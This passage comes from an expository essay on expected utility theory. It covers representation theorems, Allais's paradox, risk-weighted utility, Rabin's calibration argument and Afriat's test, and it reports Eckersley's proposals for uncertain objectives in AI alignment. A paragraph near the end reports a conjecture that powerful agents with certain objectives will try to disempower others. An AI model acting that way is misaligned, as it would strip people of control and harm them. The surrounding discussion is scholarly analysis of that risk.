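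The narrow norm could settle the matter, but only if Ruth has a utility function while she is failing to maximise it. Formalists think she has none. On the view that utility exists independently of preferences, her desire for Bangkok is still 0.75, so she should take the sure ticket and rank the mixed ticket above the gamble. Buchak thinks that anyone who takes utility to be psychologically real can often say the same, even if preferences partly define it. We interpret a person's preferences as a whole, so if all Ruth's other preferences fit 0.75, we can treat this ranking as a lapse.

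Decision theory began with the narrow norm, whose early defenders argued that people who followed it would do best over a long run of gambles. Most philosophers now prefer the wide norm and defend it by arguing for the axioms.

The wide norm also requires more than consistency. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, objects that the theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects, and that rationality can't require finite human beings to have infinitely many preferences. Many decision theorists reply that it is enough if a person could extend her preferences to a complete ranking without violating the other axioms. But then many utility functions may fit her preferences. If Ruth has compared only the sure ticket with the gamble, and prefers the sure ticket, Bangkok's utility could be anything above 0.6. The mixed ticket is the best of the three if that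 utility is 0.65, but the sure ticket is best if it is 0.75.

### What if utility measures something else?

The rule gives real advice if we can find a person's utilities without first asking how she ranks the acts. Thoma's example is someone deciding whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 100. At even odds, the boat has an expected utility of 110, so she should go. If the numbers measure how strongly she desires each outcome, and she can tell this by introspection, she can work out the answer before she has any preference between the boat and home. Thoma adds that the advice is useful only to people who can introspect in this way.

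It is less obvious why she should average the strengths of her desires. A second woman could have the same desires and beliefs but rank acts by the average of the square roots of these numbers. Home then scores 10 and the boat about 9.3 (the average of 14.1 and 4.5), so she stays at home. Her preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because she ranks every lottery by the average of some quantity. By the theorem, she too has a utility function, which is the square root of her strength of desire. The theorem therefore fits both women equally well, even though they choose differently.

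If utility only represents preferences, the rule gives no independent advice. The rule does give advice if utility measures strength of desire, but the theorem doesn't show that we ought to follow that advice.

Realists therefore need another argument for averaging. The long-run argument is weak here because few people will decide about a year on a boat often enough for the results to average out. Thoma reports a better argument from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Most realists take utility to capture everything a person cares about, so when she is uncertain, she should go by her best estimate of how much utility she will get. To show that this estimate should be an expectation, Pettigrew uses a result of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If someone weights the possible values in a way that doesn't give an expectation, some estimate that is an expectation will be closer to the truth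 whatever happens.

This is a good reason to estimate the value of the boat at 110. A cautious person could accept the estimate and still refuse to choose by it, because she also cares about the risk of ending up with 20. Pettigrew can answer that the numbers 200 and 20 already reflect everything she cares about. But her desire for a year on a sound boat concerns only one outcome, and it isn't clear how it could include her attitude to the spread between that outcome and another. This doubt is the starting point for theories that weight risk.

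We could also take utility to measure how good the outcomes are. Wedgwood reaches such a view by asking what preferences would have to be for every rational person's preferences to satisfy the axioms. They can't be likings, because a rational person can like a man's company for his wit and also dislike it for his callousness. They can't be choices either, because what it is reasonable to choose can depend on what else is available. Someone torn between a career in the army and one in the church may be willing to choose either. If the army then offers a second post that is identical except for an extra $500 in salary, she will rule out the original post but not the church. Judged by her choices, she now prefers the church to the original post, although she didn't before, and fixed utilities can't represent that change.

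Choosing the option you believe is probably better doesn't work either. Suppose you are 51% confident that A is better than B by 1 point, and 49% confident that B is better by 100 points. You believe A is probably better, but choosing it would be foolish because B is better by about 48 points on average.

Wedgwood finds only one workable interpretation, in which preferring A to B means expecting more goodness from A. But then expected goodness determines what it is rational to choose, and utility is redundant. The axioms hold because we have defined preferences as averages, so we can't use the axioms to argue that goodness is what we should average. Wedgwood concedes that it seems permissible to be risk-averse about any goodness we can identify before we have a theory of rational choice. He ends up recommending that we choose by the expectation of a special value he calls choiceworthiness.

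### From "as if" to "ought"

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject any attempt to use a theorem to establish that we ought to maximise expected utility. The usual argument starts from the premise that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. If they do, a theorem guarantees that some pair of utilities and probabilities represents us as maximising expected utility. The conclusion is that we ought to maximise expected utility.

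It follows only that we ought to be people whom such a pair *represents* as maximisers. Being represented that way doesn't make us maximisers, just as representing a cash machine as a hard-working bank teller doesn't make it one.

Meacham and Weisberg illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would put her there, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, which no longer match his desires. In another example, Jones prefers to pour a fine whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. He still satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences fit some utility function, such as a puritan's.

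To criticise Jones, we need an assumption that the philosopher David Christensen calls Representation Accuracy. According to this assumption, if a unique pair of utilities and probabilities represents someone as an expected utility maximiser, that pair describes her actual desires and degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg think the assumption is either unjustified or useless.

It lacks evidence as a claim about psychology. Experiments suggest that people regularly break the axioms, so nobody knows what goes on in the minds of people who satisfy them all. *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier draft of Meacham and Weisberg's paper, compares it to a claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. We have no evidence for or against that claim, and we can imagine perfect utilitarians who still get hungry.

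If the assumption is a definition, the norm is empty. It doesn't apply to people who break the axioms, because they have no utilities in the defined sense, and people who satisfy the axioms can't violate it, because they automatically maximise their utilities in that sense.

The draft also questions the last step of the argument. Suppose that if I wear a seat belt, I will drive faster. I ought to wear a seat belt, but it doesn't follow that I ought to drive faster. Similarly, even if everyone who satisfied the axioms would in fact maximise expected utility, it wouldn't follow that we ought to maximise it. This objection works well against the psychological version of Representation Accuracy. It works less well against the version that is true by definition, because satisfying the axioms would then be the same thing as maximising, so if we ought to do one, we ought to do the other.

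Christensen proposes to replace the assumption with a norm. If Ruth is more confident of rain than of dry weather, she ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if it is dry. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm constrains only the order of her degrees of belief, so degrees of belief like Zynda's, which aren't probabilities, satisfy it too. Christensen offers the norm in defence of probabilities, so even if that defence succeeded, it wouldn't show that Jones should drink his whisky.

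One could also make the weaker claim that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this only repeats the demand to satisfy the axioms, which was the first premise of the argument, so the theorem adds nothing. A formalist can accept this, because she already takes the axioms to be the norm. Meacham and Weisberg's arguments are therefore strongest against people who want the narrow norm and hope to derive it from the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg would rather defend maximising expected utility as we defend ethical claims, by weighing its advantages and testing it against our judgements about cases.

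### Choices that nobody has made before

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that utilities which only measure preferences can't restrict what someone chooses in a new situation. Suppose Ruth is offered either a trip to Oslo, which she has never compared with anything, or a gamble with a 50% chance of a trip to Cardiff and a 50% chance of a trip to Amsterdam. Neither choice can be a mistake, because we can give Oslo a utility above 0.5 if she takes it and below 0.5 if she takes the gamble. Buchak (2009), in a review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, accepts most of his case but not his final conclusion.

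Her existing preferences limit her next choice. If she prefers Oslo to a 50% chance of Cardiff, she can't also prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff to Oslo unless she changes her mind. Bermúdez's objection is therefore strongest for outcomes that are entirely new to her.

He also discusses counting only "considered" preferences, where a person's choices agree with what she says she prefers. Suppose Ruth says she prefers Oslo to Dublin but chooses Dublin. She has to decide whether to endorse her words or her choice. To decide, she needs a considered preference about which to endorse, and the same question can arise about that preference.

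If utility measured goodness, we could say that Ruth was wrong to choose Oslo even the first time. But Bermúdez thinks goodness couldn't guide her, because she can rely only on her beliefs about what is good. He also argues that a theory can set a standard for choices only because of its role in deliberation. He concludes from these points, and from further arguments about how to describe outcomes and how to choose over time, that decision theory can neither guide nor assess choices.

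Buchak finds this puzzling, because Bermúdez also wants to assess things that people can't use the theory to deliberate about, such as whether they have set up the problem properly. She thinks it more plausible that a theory can assess a choice without helping anyone make it. Thoma agrees that this is possible. If most people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb, the theory could be right about which choices are rational and still be a poor guide to making them.

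### Is it a fault to give so little advice?

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that normative decision theory needs the reading of utilities as mere representations of preferences. On that reading, the axioms are still norms, and we can argue about them directly, which Buchak counts as an important advantage of the theorems. For example, a classic argument for transitivity is that someone with cyclic preferences would accept a series of trades that leaves her poorer.

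The philosopher James Dreier goes further and defends decision theory, with utility constructed from preferences, as a theory of practical rationality for followers of David Hume. Hume thought reason can't criticise our ultimate ends. It is not contrary to reason, he wrote, "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A Humean wants a theory that Ruth can use to find where her preferences among acts don't fit her preferences among outcomes, not one that prescribes how much she should like Bangkok.

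Some of the axioms have a simple defence. Suppose Ruth prefers Bangkok to Dublin, and two offers differ only in which of these cities she gets if it rains. If she prefers the offer with Dublin, she has failed, as Buchak puts it, to connect her preferences about means to her preferences about ends. Buchak admits that not every axiom can be defended so simply.

Even to demand only consistency, we may have to judge which preferences are reasonable. Suppose Ruth prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Dublin and Dublin to Cardiff. She explains that her cousin in Dublin would be hurt if she went to Cardiff instead, but wouldn't mind if she went to Bangkok. "Cardiff, with a hurt cousin" is then a different outcome from Cardiff, so her preferences don't form a cycle. Her explanation would be less convincing if she said only that Cardiff is a different outcome whenever Dublin is the alternative.

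Thoma describes several rules for when to count two outcomes as different. Dreier counts them as different if the person actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. The philosopher John Broome does so only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. On Broome's rule, we can't tell whether Ruth's preferences are consistent until we know which preferences it is rational to have, a question Hume's followers had hoped to avoid.

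The philosopher David Velleman gives a reason to satisfy the axioms, and it fits well with the idea of a utility function as a short description. He thinks a person has reason to want preferences that one utility function and one probability function can describe, because they make her easier to understand, both for herself and for others. This may well be a reason, but it doesn't favour any particular utility function, since a gambler who would rather lose his house than leave the table is as easy to describe as a man who would rather keep it.

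How much the axioms guide Ruth's choice depends on which preferences she is willing to change. Buchak points out that if reason can't change our desires, there is only one way to bring our preferences among acts into line with them. Holding one of Ruth's preferences fixed has a similar effect. Her ranking of sure, gamble, mixed is inconsistent. If she is surest that the gamble beats the mixed ticket, only the last row of the table remains, and she should take the gamble. If she is surest that the sure ticket beats the gamble, the mixed ticket must beat the gamble too, and she still has to choose between the sure ticket and the mixed one. She can't use the axioms to decide which of these preferences to keep.

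## What goes wrong when the function does not fit the preferences?

Ruth's ranking of sure, gamble, mixed fits no utility function, but she might have given it carelessly. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais found two choices that people make deliberately and that no utility function fits. A function can also fit every choice we used to build it and still be badly wrong about the next one. This error is harder to notice because no choice so far contradicts the function.

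### Allais's two questions

Allais put his questions to Savage during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, where Savage was presenting his axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the version that Savage later printed, with prizes in dollars. The first question is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is a choice between Gambles 3 and 4:

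- Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4 and expected many readers to do the same. In the first question, the chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of winning nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so people choose the larger prize.

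To find his utilities, let nothing have utility 0, $500,000 have utility 1, and $2,500,000 have utility v. Then his two choices require

1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v < 1.1

0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No value of v meets both conditions, though each can be met on its own. If an adviser had asked Savage only the first question, she would have put v below 1.1 and told him to take Gamble 3. If she had asked only the second, she would have put v above 1.1 and told him to take Gamble 2. Either way, following the rule would have gone against one of his preferences, and which one would have depended only on the question she asked.

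Economists have mostly treated Allais's example as evidence that real people don't maximise expected utility. Mongin (2019) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was concerned with "the rational man" rather than "the real man". Allais claimed that a very prudent person who understood probability could rightly choose Gambles 1 and 4.

### How Savage changed his mind

Savage decided that he had made a mistake. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets that would produce all four gambles.

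| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice makes no difference in either question. If one of the first eleven comes up, he faces the same choice in both questions, between a gift of $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the gift, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes his caveat that in an important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are entirely subjective.

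Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's reasoning step by step. He finds that he prefers the gift assuming one of the first eleven tickets comes up, and that he is indifferent assuming one of the others does. He combines these into a preference for Gamble 3, without arguing that rationality requires him to satisfy an axiom. But he already prefers Gamble 4, and no step of the reasoning removes that preference. On their account, he compares the two preferences and finds that he no longer has the old one.

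The table didn't determine which choice Savage should change. Someone who would rather have the 10 in 11 chance could study the same table, keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. A third person could reject Savage's first step if she cares about certainty. The last 89 tickets are the same for Gambles 1 and 2, but they help make Gamble 1 certain.

### Do other people correct the choice?

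The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa calls behaviour rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that standard, experiments can help show whether Allais's choices are errors. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such preferences once they see the problem. The experiments that psychologists and economists had run by then, which Mongin reviews, gave mixed results.

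In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people a version of Allais's questions as investment problems. He then showed them two written answers that supposedly came from earlier participants. One defended Gambles 2 and 4 with a version of the independence axiom, and the other defended Gambles 1 and 4 by appealing to the value of certainty. The participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated this with slightly different problems, then interviewed the participants face to face. They moved towards the axiom in the interviews, but he didn't report how many ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted.

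Paul Slovic and Tversky thought participants in the interviews might take an explanation as an attempt to persuade them. So in 1974 they gave each participant a written argument against his own choices and then let him choose again. In the second round, 17 of the 29 participants made Allais's choices. In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky had different people rate the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly fitted expected utility. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile the two experiments and drew no conclusion. Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let participants discuss the reasons among themselves before they chose again. They moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept Allais's choices.

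Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck used a more direct method in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They gave participants a financial incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then asked them to choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had picked could reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. This is better evidence for Savage's view than the earlier interviews, although people who have just endorsed a rule may be unusually keen to obey it.

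In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that Savage's case for his axioms as norms relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so its defenders can't simply dismiss the evidence. Some economists want public policy to steer people towards the choices they would make if they avoided errors. Dietrich and colleagues reply that Savage's example doesn't support this, because a policymaker would need to know which of someone else's choices was the mistake, and Savage decided which of his own was by consulting his "purely personal taste".

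### Changing the description instead

If people still choose Gambles 1 and 4 after thinking it over, we could keep their preferences and describe them differently. Buchak thinks people may reasonably care about features of a gamble that its average leaves out, such as its worst result or how spread out its results are. In her risk-weighted theory, a person has a utility function, a probability function and a third function, r, which measures how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better.

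To value a gamble this way, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then take the improvement from the worst outcome to the next one up, and multiply it by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that next outcome. Do the same for each further improvement and add the results. For a gamble with two outcomes, this gives

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, the result is always the expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement, so the person is cautious even when we measure outcomes in utility.

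Suppose Ruth has r(p) = p², and gets 1 unit of utility from $500,000 and 2 units from $2,500,000. Gamble 2 gives her a 99% chance of at least $500,000, which contributes 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801. Its 10% chance of a further unit of utility adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

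In the last column, Gamble 1 ranks above Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3, which matches Savage's initial preferences. The new description is only slightly longer than the old one, because p² takes few symbols to write. Buchak treats r as up to each person, just as their utilities are, though we can still ask whether a particular r is reasonable.

The main objection to the theory is that it gives up the principle Savage used to correct himself. *REU Maximizers Choose Dominated Options* shows that this principle is violated by the preferences of someone called Rhoda, who would also value $2,500,000 twice as much as $500,000. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that people who violate such an axiom will sometimes avoid free information, and Ruth does this.

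Suppose she holds Gamble 1, and someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven and then let her swap to Gamble 2. If it is one of the eleven, swapping gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Her $500,000 is worth only 1, so she will swap. If it is one of the others, swapping makes no difference. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking Gamble 2, which she now values at 0.9901, less than the $500,000. She would rather pay a small fee out of the $500,000 to avoid hearing the news, even though she could keep the whole sum by listening and not swapping.

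A defender of the theory can say that Ruth should decide now not to swap and then stick to it. That requires her to turn down the swap when she would prefer to accept it. The defender could instead count the fee as a fair price for protection against her later choice.

### The parent who wants to toss a coin

Risk weights don't solve every problem with independence. In an example from the LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory*, a mother has one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. If each child getting the car has utility 1, the toss also has an expected utility of 1, so expected utility can't represent her preference for the toss. Risk-weighted utility can't represent it either, because neither result of the toss is better than the other and the calculation again gives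 1.

We can fix this by changing the outcomes. For the mother, "my son gets the car after a fair toss" could be slightly better than "my son gets the car", and the same for her daughter. The post warns that this weakens the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. The axioms would then require the mother to rank a lottery in which her son is certain to get the car after a fair toss, and there is no such lottery. According to the post, Bolker's axioms avoid the assumption.

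The post favors keeping the outcomes and changing what indifference means. On its reading, a von Neumann–Morgenstern preference is one strong enough to matter beside the other things at stake. The mother can then like the toss better and still count as indifferent, as long as she wouldn't give up anything important for it. Suppose either child getting the car has utility 1 and nobody getting it has utility 0. An option that gives each child a 49% chance and leaves a 2% chance that nobody gets the car has an expected utility of 0.98, so she has to prefer picking a child.

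The post calls this reasonable because a mother who picks her son can favour her daughter another time. But some parents would accept a 2% risk for a fair toss, and the function misdescribes their preferences. The function still fits the other parents' preferences because it no longer describes the wish for fairness.

### From small bets to large ones

A utility function that fits every choice so far can still be badly wrong about others. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a result of this kind in 2000. Suppose Ruth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was. Suppose also that she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, and that an extra dollar never adds more utility when she is richer.

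Write m(w) for the utility of one more dollar when her wealth is w. Her refusal means that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. Each of the 110 dollars she might win is worth at least m(w + 110), and each of the 100 she might lose is worth at most m(w − 100). Therefore

110 × m(w + 110) ≤ 100 × m(w − 100)

The two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so the utility of a dollar falls by at least 1/11 every time she becomes $210 richer. If we count in units of what a dollar is worth to her now, the next $210 adds at most 210 units, the $210 after that adds at most 10/11 as much, and so on for ever. All the money in the world can add at most

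210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

By the same calculation, each further $210 she loses lowers her utility at least 1.1 times as much as the previous $210 did.

| Amount | Most that winning it can add | Least that losing it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| $210 | 210 | 210 |
| $420 | 401 | 441 |
| $840 | 732 | 975 |
| $1,680 | 1,232 | 2,402 |
| No limit | 2,310 | no limit |

A loss of about $1,640 lowers Ruth's utility by at least 2,310 units. She should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,640 or winning a billion dollars, and no larger prize would change that. Rabin's own bound is tighter and gives the same result for a loss of only $1,000. Hardly anyone who turns down the small bet would also turn down a bet like this.

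The function doesn't have to be complicated for this to happen. Let x be the amount Ruth wins or loses, and let

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,100)

With this function, she narrowly refuses the small bet. A change in her wealth only alters the function's scale and zero point, so she refuses the bet at every level of wealth. The function's only parameter is 1,100, which makes it about as short as a utility function can be. But winning can never add more than 1 unit of utility, while losing $763 subtracts slightly more than 1, so she would turn down an even chance of losing $763 or winning any sum, however large.

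Economists disagree about what to blame. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano question the premise that anyone would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Bernoulli's logarithmic function doesn't imply such behavior, since under it Ruth refuses the bet only if she has less than $1,100.

This is a fair point about the theorem as I have just stated it for Ruth, but weaker premises lead to similar trouble.

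Suppose Ruth would refuse the small bet only until she was about $10,500 richer. By then an extra dollar would be worth less than a hundredth of what it is worth to her now, and its value can't rise as she gets richer still. She would still have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $100,000.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj blame the assumption that utility depends on total wealth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't restrict what the outcomes are, so they could be gains and losses. Suppose each dollar Ruth loses counts twice as much as each dollar she wins. She refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, because −200 + 110 is negative and her wealth doesn't enter the calculation. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,640 or winning more than $3,280. Rabin also thought that aversion to losses explained such refusals better than a utility function for wealth.

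With a function for gains and losses, we also have to know what Ruth counts as zero. Buchak cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people who expect to receive $2,000 treat anything less as a loss. If Ruth gets $1,500, the result counts as −1,000 if she expected $2,000, but as 1,500 if she expected nothing.

### An attribute that never varied

Rabin's example extends a function to larger amounts of something it already includes. A function can also leave something out. Suppose Ruth has compared dozens of jobs, all with a 40-hour week, and has always preferred the higher salary. A utility function equal to the salary fits every comparison. So does the salary minus any penalty for long hours, because the penalty was the same for every job. We can't tell from her choices which function is right, and the salary alone is the shortest.

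She then gets three new offers. Suppose that each weekly hour above 40 really matters as much to her as $1,000 a year.

| Weekly hours | Salary | Utility from salary alone | Utility with hours included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $50,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | $65,000 | 65 | 45 |
| 80 | $80,000 | 80 | 40 |

If she follows the shorter function, she takes the 80-hour job, which is the worst of the three for her. Employers often pay more for longer hours, so choosing the highest salary also tends to mean choosing the longest hours. The function still correctly describes the comparisons she made. Adding the words "for jobs of 40 hours a week" would have prevented the mistake.

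### Should people stop talking about their utility functions?

People can also be wrong about their own utility function, and the mistake can affect their whole lives. In the LessWrong post *Against utility functions*, Qiaochu Yuan argues that people should stop using utility functions when they discuss ethics for humans. He worries about people who believe they know their utility function and draw bizarre conclusions from it, and even more about people who act on those conclusions. He thinks inconsistent preferences may protect them, because a person who makes herself consistent in the wrong direction can do great harm.

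One commenter says utility functions are more than a metaphor, because any consistent preferences over lotteries must have that structure. Yuan answers that the theorem behind this claim has hidden assumptions, for example that people know probabilities and utilities to any precision and make a single plan for all time. Another commenter replies that the theorem doesn't need these assumptions, which only describe an agent that calculates its utilities. Planning everything in advance is also mathematically equivalent to deciding as you go, although the calculation may become enormous. These replies are right about the theorem, but they don't help a person who has to work out what her utility function is before she can follow it.

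The commenters also disagree about how harmful inconsistency is. The usual warning is that someone with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose her money. Yuan replies that such a person can refuse bets from people she doesn't trust. One critic answers that people can do similar harm to themselves by spending effort on decisions that leave them where they started. Another describes a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he has one. He may always want both intimacy and freedom, but notice only the one he lacks. If so, looking for a relationship that allows some freedom would help him more than deleting one of his preferences.

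In an earlier post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala accepts that a sufficiently complicated function could model a person's preferences, but doubts that it would be the most useful model. Sotala suggests decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible results, and each result she considers adds support for one option. She chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold.

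Sotala gives an example with two options. Option A gives 200 units if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B gives −500 and 500 for the same events. If the events are equally likely, both options have an expected utility of 0. But whenever the person thinks about the first event, A looks better by 700, and whenever she thinks about the second, B looks better by the same amount. If she chooses once one option's total lead reaches a threshold of 1,400, she picks A after thinking about the first event two more times than the second. The threshold is higher for important decisions, so they take longer. A utility function alone does not explain these delays or the wavering before a choice.

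One critic replies that economists can already predict a great deal with a much simpler model, for example that people buy less of a good when its price rises. He also doubts that decision field theory has been useful outside artificial laboratory tasks. Sotala concedes that utility functions can be a useful simplification for people in some situations. The examples above seem to support this, since the function for Ruth's salary worked until her hours changed.

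### Keeping the objective uncertain

Sotala thinks utility functions suit artificial agents better than they suit people, because designers want such agents to be predictable and have stable preferences. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, disagrees about high-stakes systems, such as those that allocate medical care or control weapons. These systems have to weigh objectives that can't be traded off without violating strong moral intuitions.

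He relies on results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations. Four intuitions from one of these results lead to a cycle:

1. Start with a small, equal and very happy population. Making everyone in it happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
2. If enough people are added, an equal population of the same total size, in which everyone has a life only slightly better than that, is at least as good as the unequal one.
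3. Making everyone in this equal population a little happier is an improvement.
4. The small, very happy population is at least as good as the large one that results, where lives are still only just worth living.

The third step is a strict improvement and no other step makes things worse, so the final population must be better than the first. This contradicts the fourth intuition, so no utility function can satisfy all four.

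Eckersley proposes to leave some of these comparisons undecided. He proves that a system has to leave at least two of the four undecided. If it accepts the first three judgements, transitivity makes the large population better than the small one, so the system can't treat that comparison as open.

He also proposes giving each possible ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four intuitions, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle with n + 1 steps, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

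A system that cannot tell which of two options is better still needs a rule for what to do. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or look for a better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If the system can assign each option a probability of being best, it could take the most probable one when the margin is large enough and otherwise ask for supervision.

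The margin matters because uncertain rankings can produce a cycle, as the buyer's three criteria for cars did. Suppose a system thinks the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. If it compares two options at a time and always picks the one more likely to be better, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a 2/3 probability of being right. If it compares all three at once, each has a 1/3 chance of being best, so it asks for help.

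Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. Uncertainty alone may not make the second true, because an agent can assign probabilities to several utility functions, put them on a common scale and maximise their weighted average. That average is itself a single utility function, and the agent would pursue it as firmly as any other.

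## If some utility function fits any behaviour, when does fitting one tell us anything?

Any behaviour fits expected utility if we have enough freedom to redescribe outcomes. A mother who would rather toss a coin than pick which child gets her car fits once we count "my son gets the car after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. For any agent, we can assign utility 1 to every complete history of observations and actions in which it acts exactly as it does, and 0 to all other histories. Its usual behaviour then guarantees the maximum utility of 1. By this standard, a pocket calculator maximises utility, and so did Savage when he chose Gambles 1 and 4.

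*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a LessWrong post about when it helps to describe an agent by its goals, starts from this trivial function. One commenter objects that some behaviour fits no utility function, but this is true only of functions that give each state a number. Suppose an agent always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move shows that it prefers the new state, its preferences form a cycle, which no numbering of the states can match. A function of whole histories can still fit this behaviour by giving 1 to histories in which B follows every A, C follows every B and A follows every C.

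The commenter then objects that such a function predicts nothing. If we have seen only the history ABCA, many functions fit it, and only some of them predict that the agent goes to B next. The objection is right about a function fitted to a list of past moves. A function built from the agent's rule does predict the next move, but only because we had to know the rule to write the function.

### Purchases that no utility function fits

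Economists can sometimes refute the claim that a shopper maximises utility, because they restrict what her utility may depend on. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out exactly which purchases at known prices fit a utility function that depends only on the goods she buys and increases with their quantity.

Recall the shopper with two coins a day who bought tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and milk on Wednesday. Her drink cost two coins each day. On Monday a coffee cost only one coin, as did a milk on Tuesday and a tea on Wednesday. Afriat's test looks for a utility U for each purchase and a positive number λ for each day, which we can think of as the value of a coin on that day. For any two days s and t, the numbers must satisfy

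U(purchase s) ≤ U(purchase t) + λₜ × (cost of purchase s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t)

On Monday she could have had a coffee and kept a coin to spend on something else, so the coffee must be worth less to her than the tea by at least the value of that coin. Her three purchases therefore require

U(coffee) ≤ U(tea) − λ(Monday)

U(milk) ≤ U(coffee) − λ(Tuesday)

U(tea) ≤ U(milk) − λ(Wednesday)

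Adding these inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −(λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday) + λ(Wednesday)), which is impossible because each λ is positive. So no utility function of the permitted kind fits her purchases. If tea had cost three coins on Wednesday, one would have fit. Utilities of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for milk would then meet every condition, with a coin worth 1 on Monday and Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday.

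Afriat proved that when such numbers exist, some increasing and concave utility function fits all the purchases. Concave means that the function's graph never bends upwards. A finite list of purchases therefore can't rule out concavity unless it rules out every increasing utility function.

The test needs both restrictions. If utility could depend on the day, we could give 1 to tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and milk on Wednesday, and 0 to everything else. If utility didn't have to rise with more goods, a constant function would fit, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them. Passing the test also means little unless the shopper could have failed it. If prices never change and she spends more every week, she can always afford last week's basket, but she couldn't have afforded this week's basket in any earlier week. Her purchases then can't form a cycle,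 whatever she buys.

### The exit of a maze

We can also allow any utility function but penalise longer ones. On this proposal, a utility function tells us something about an agent if it is shorter than a direct description of what the agent does.

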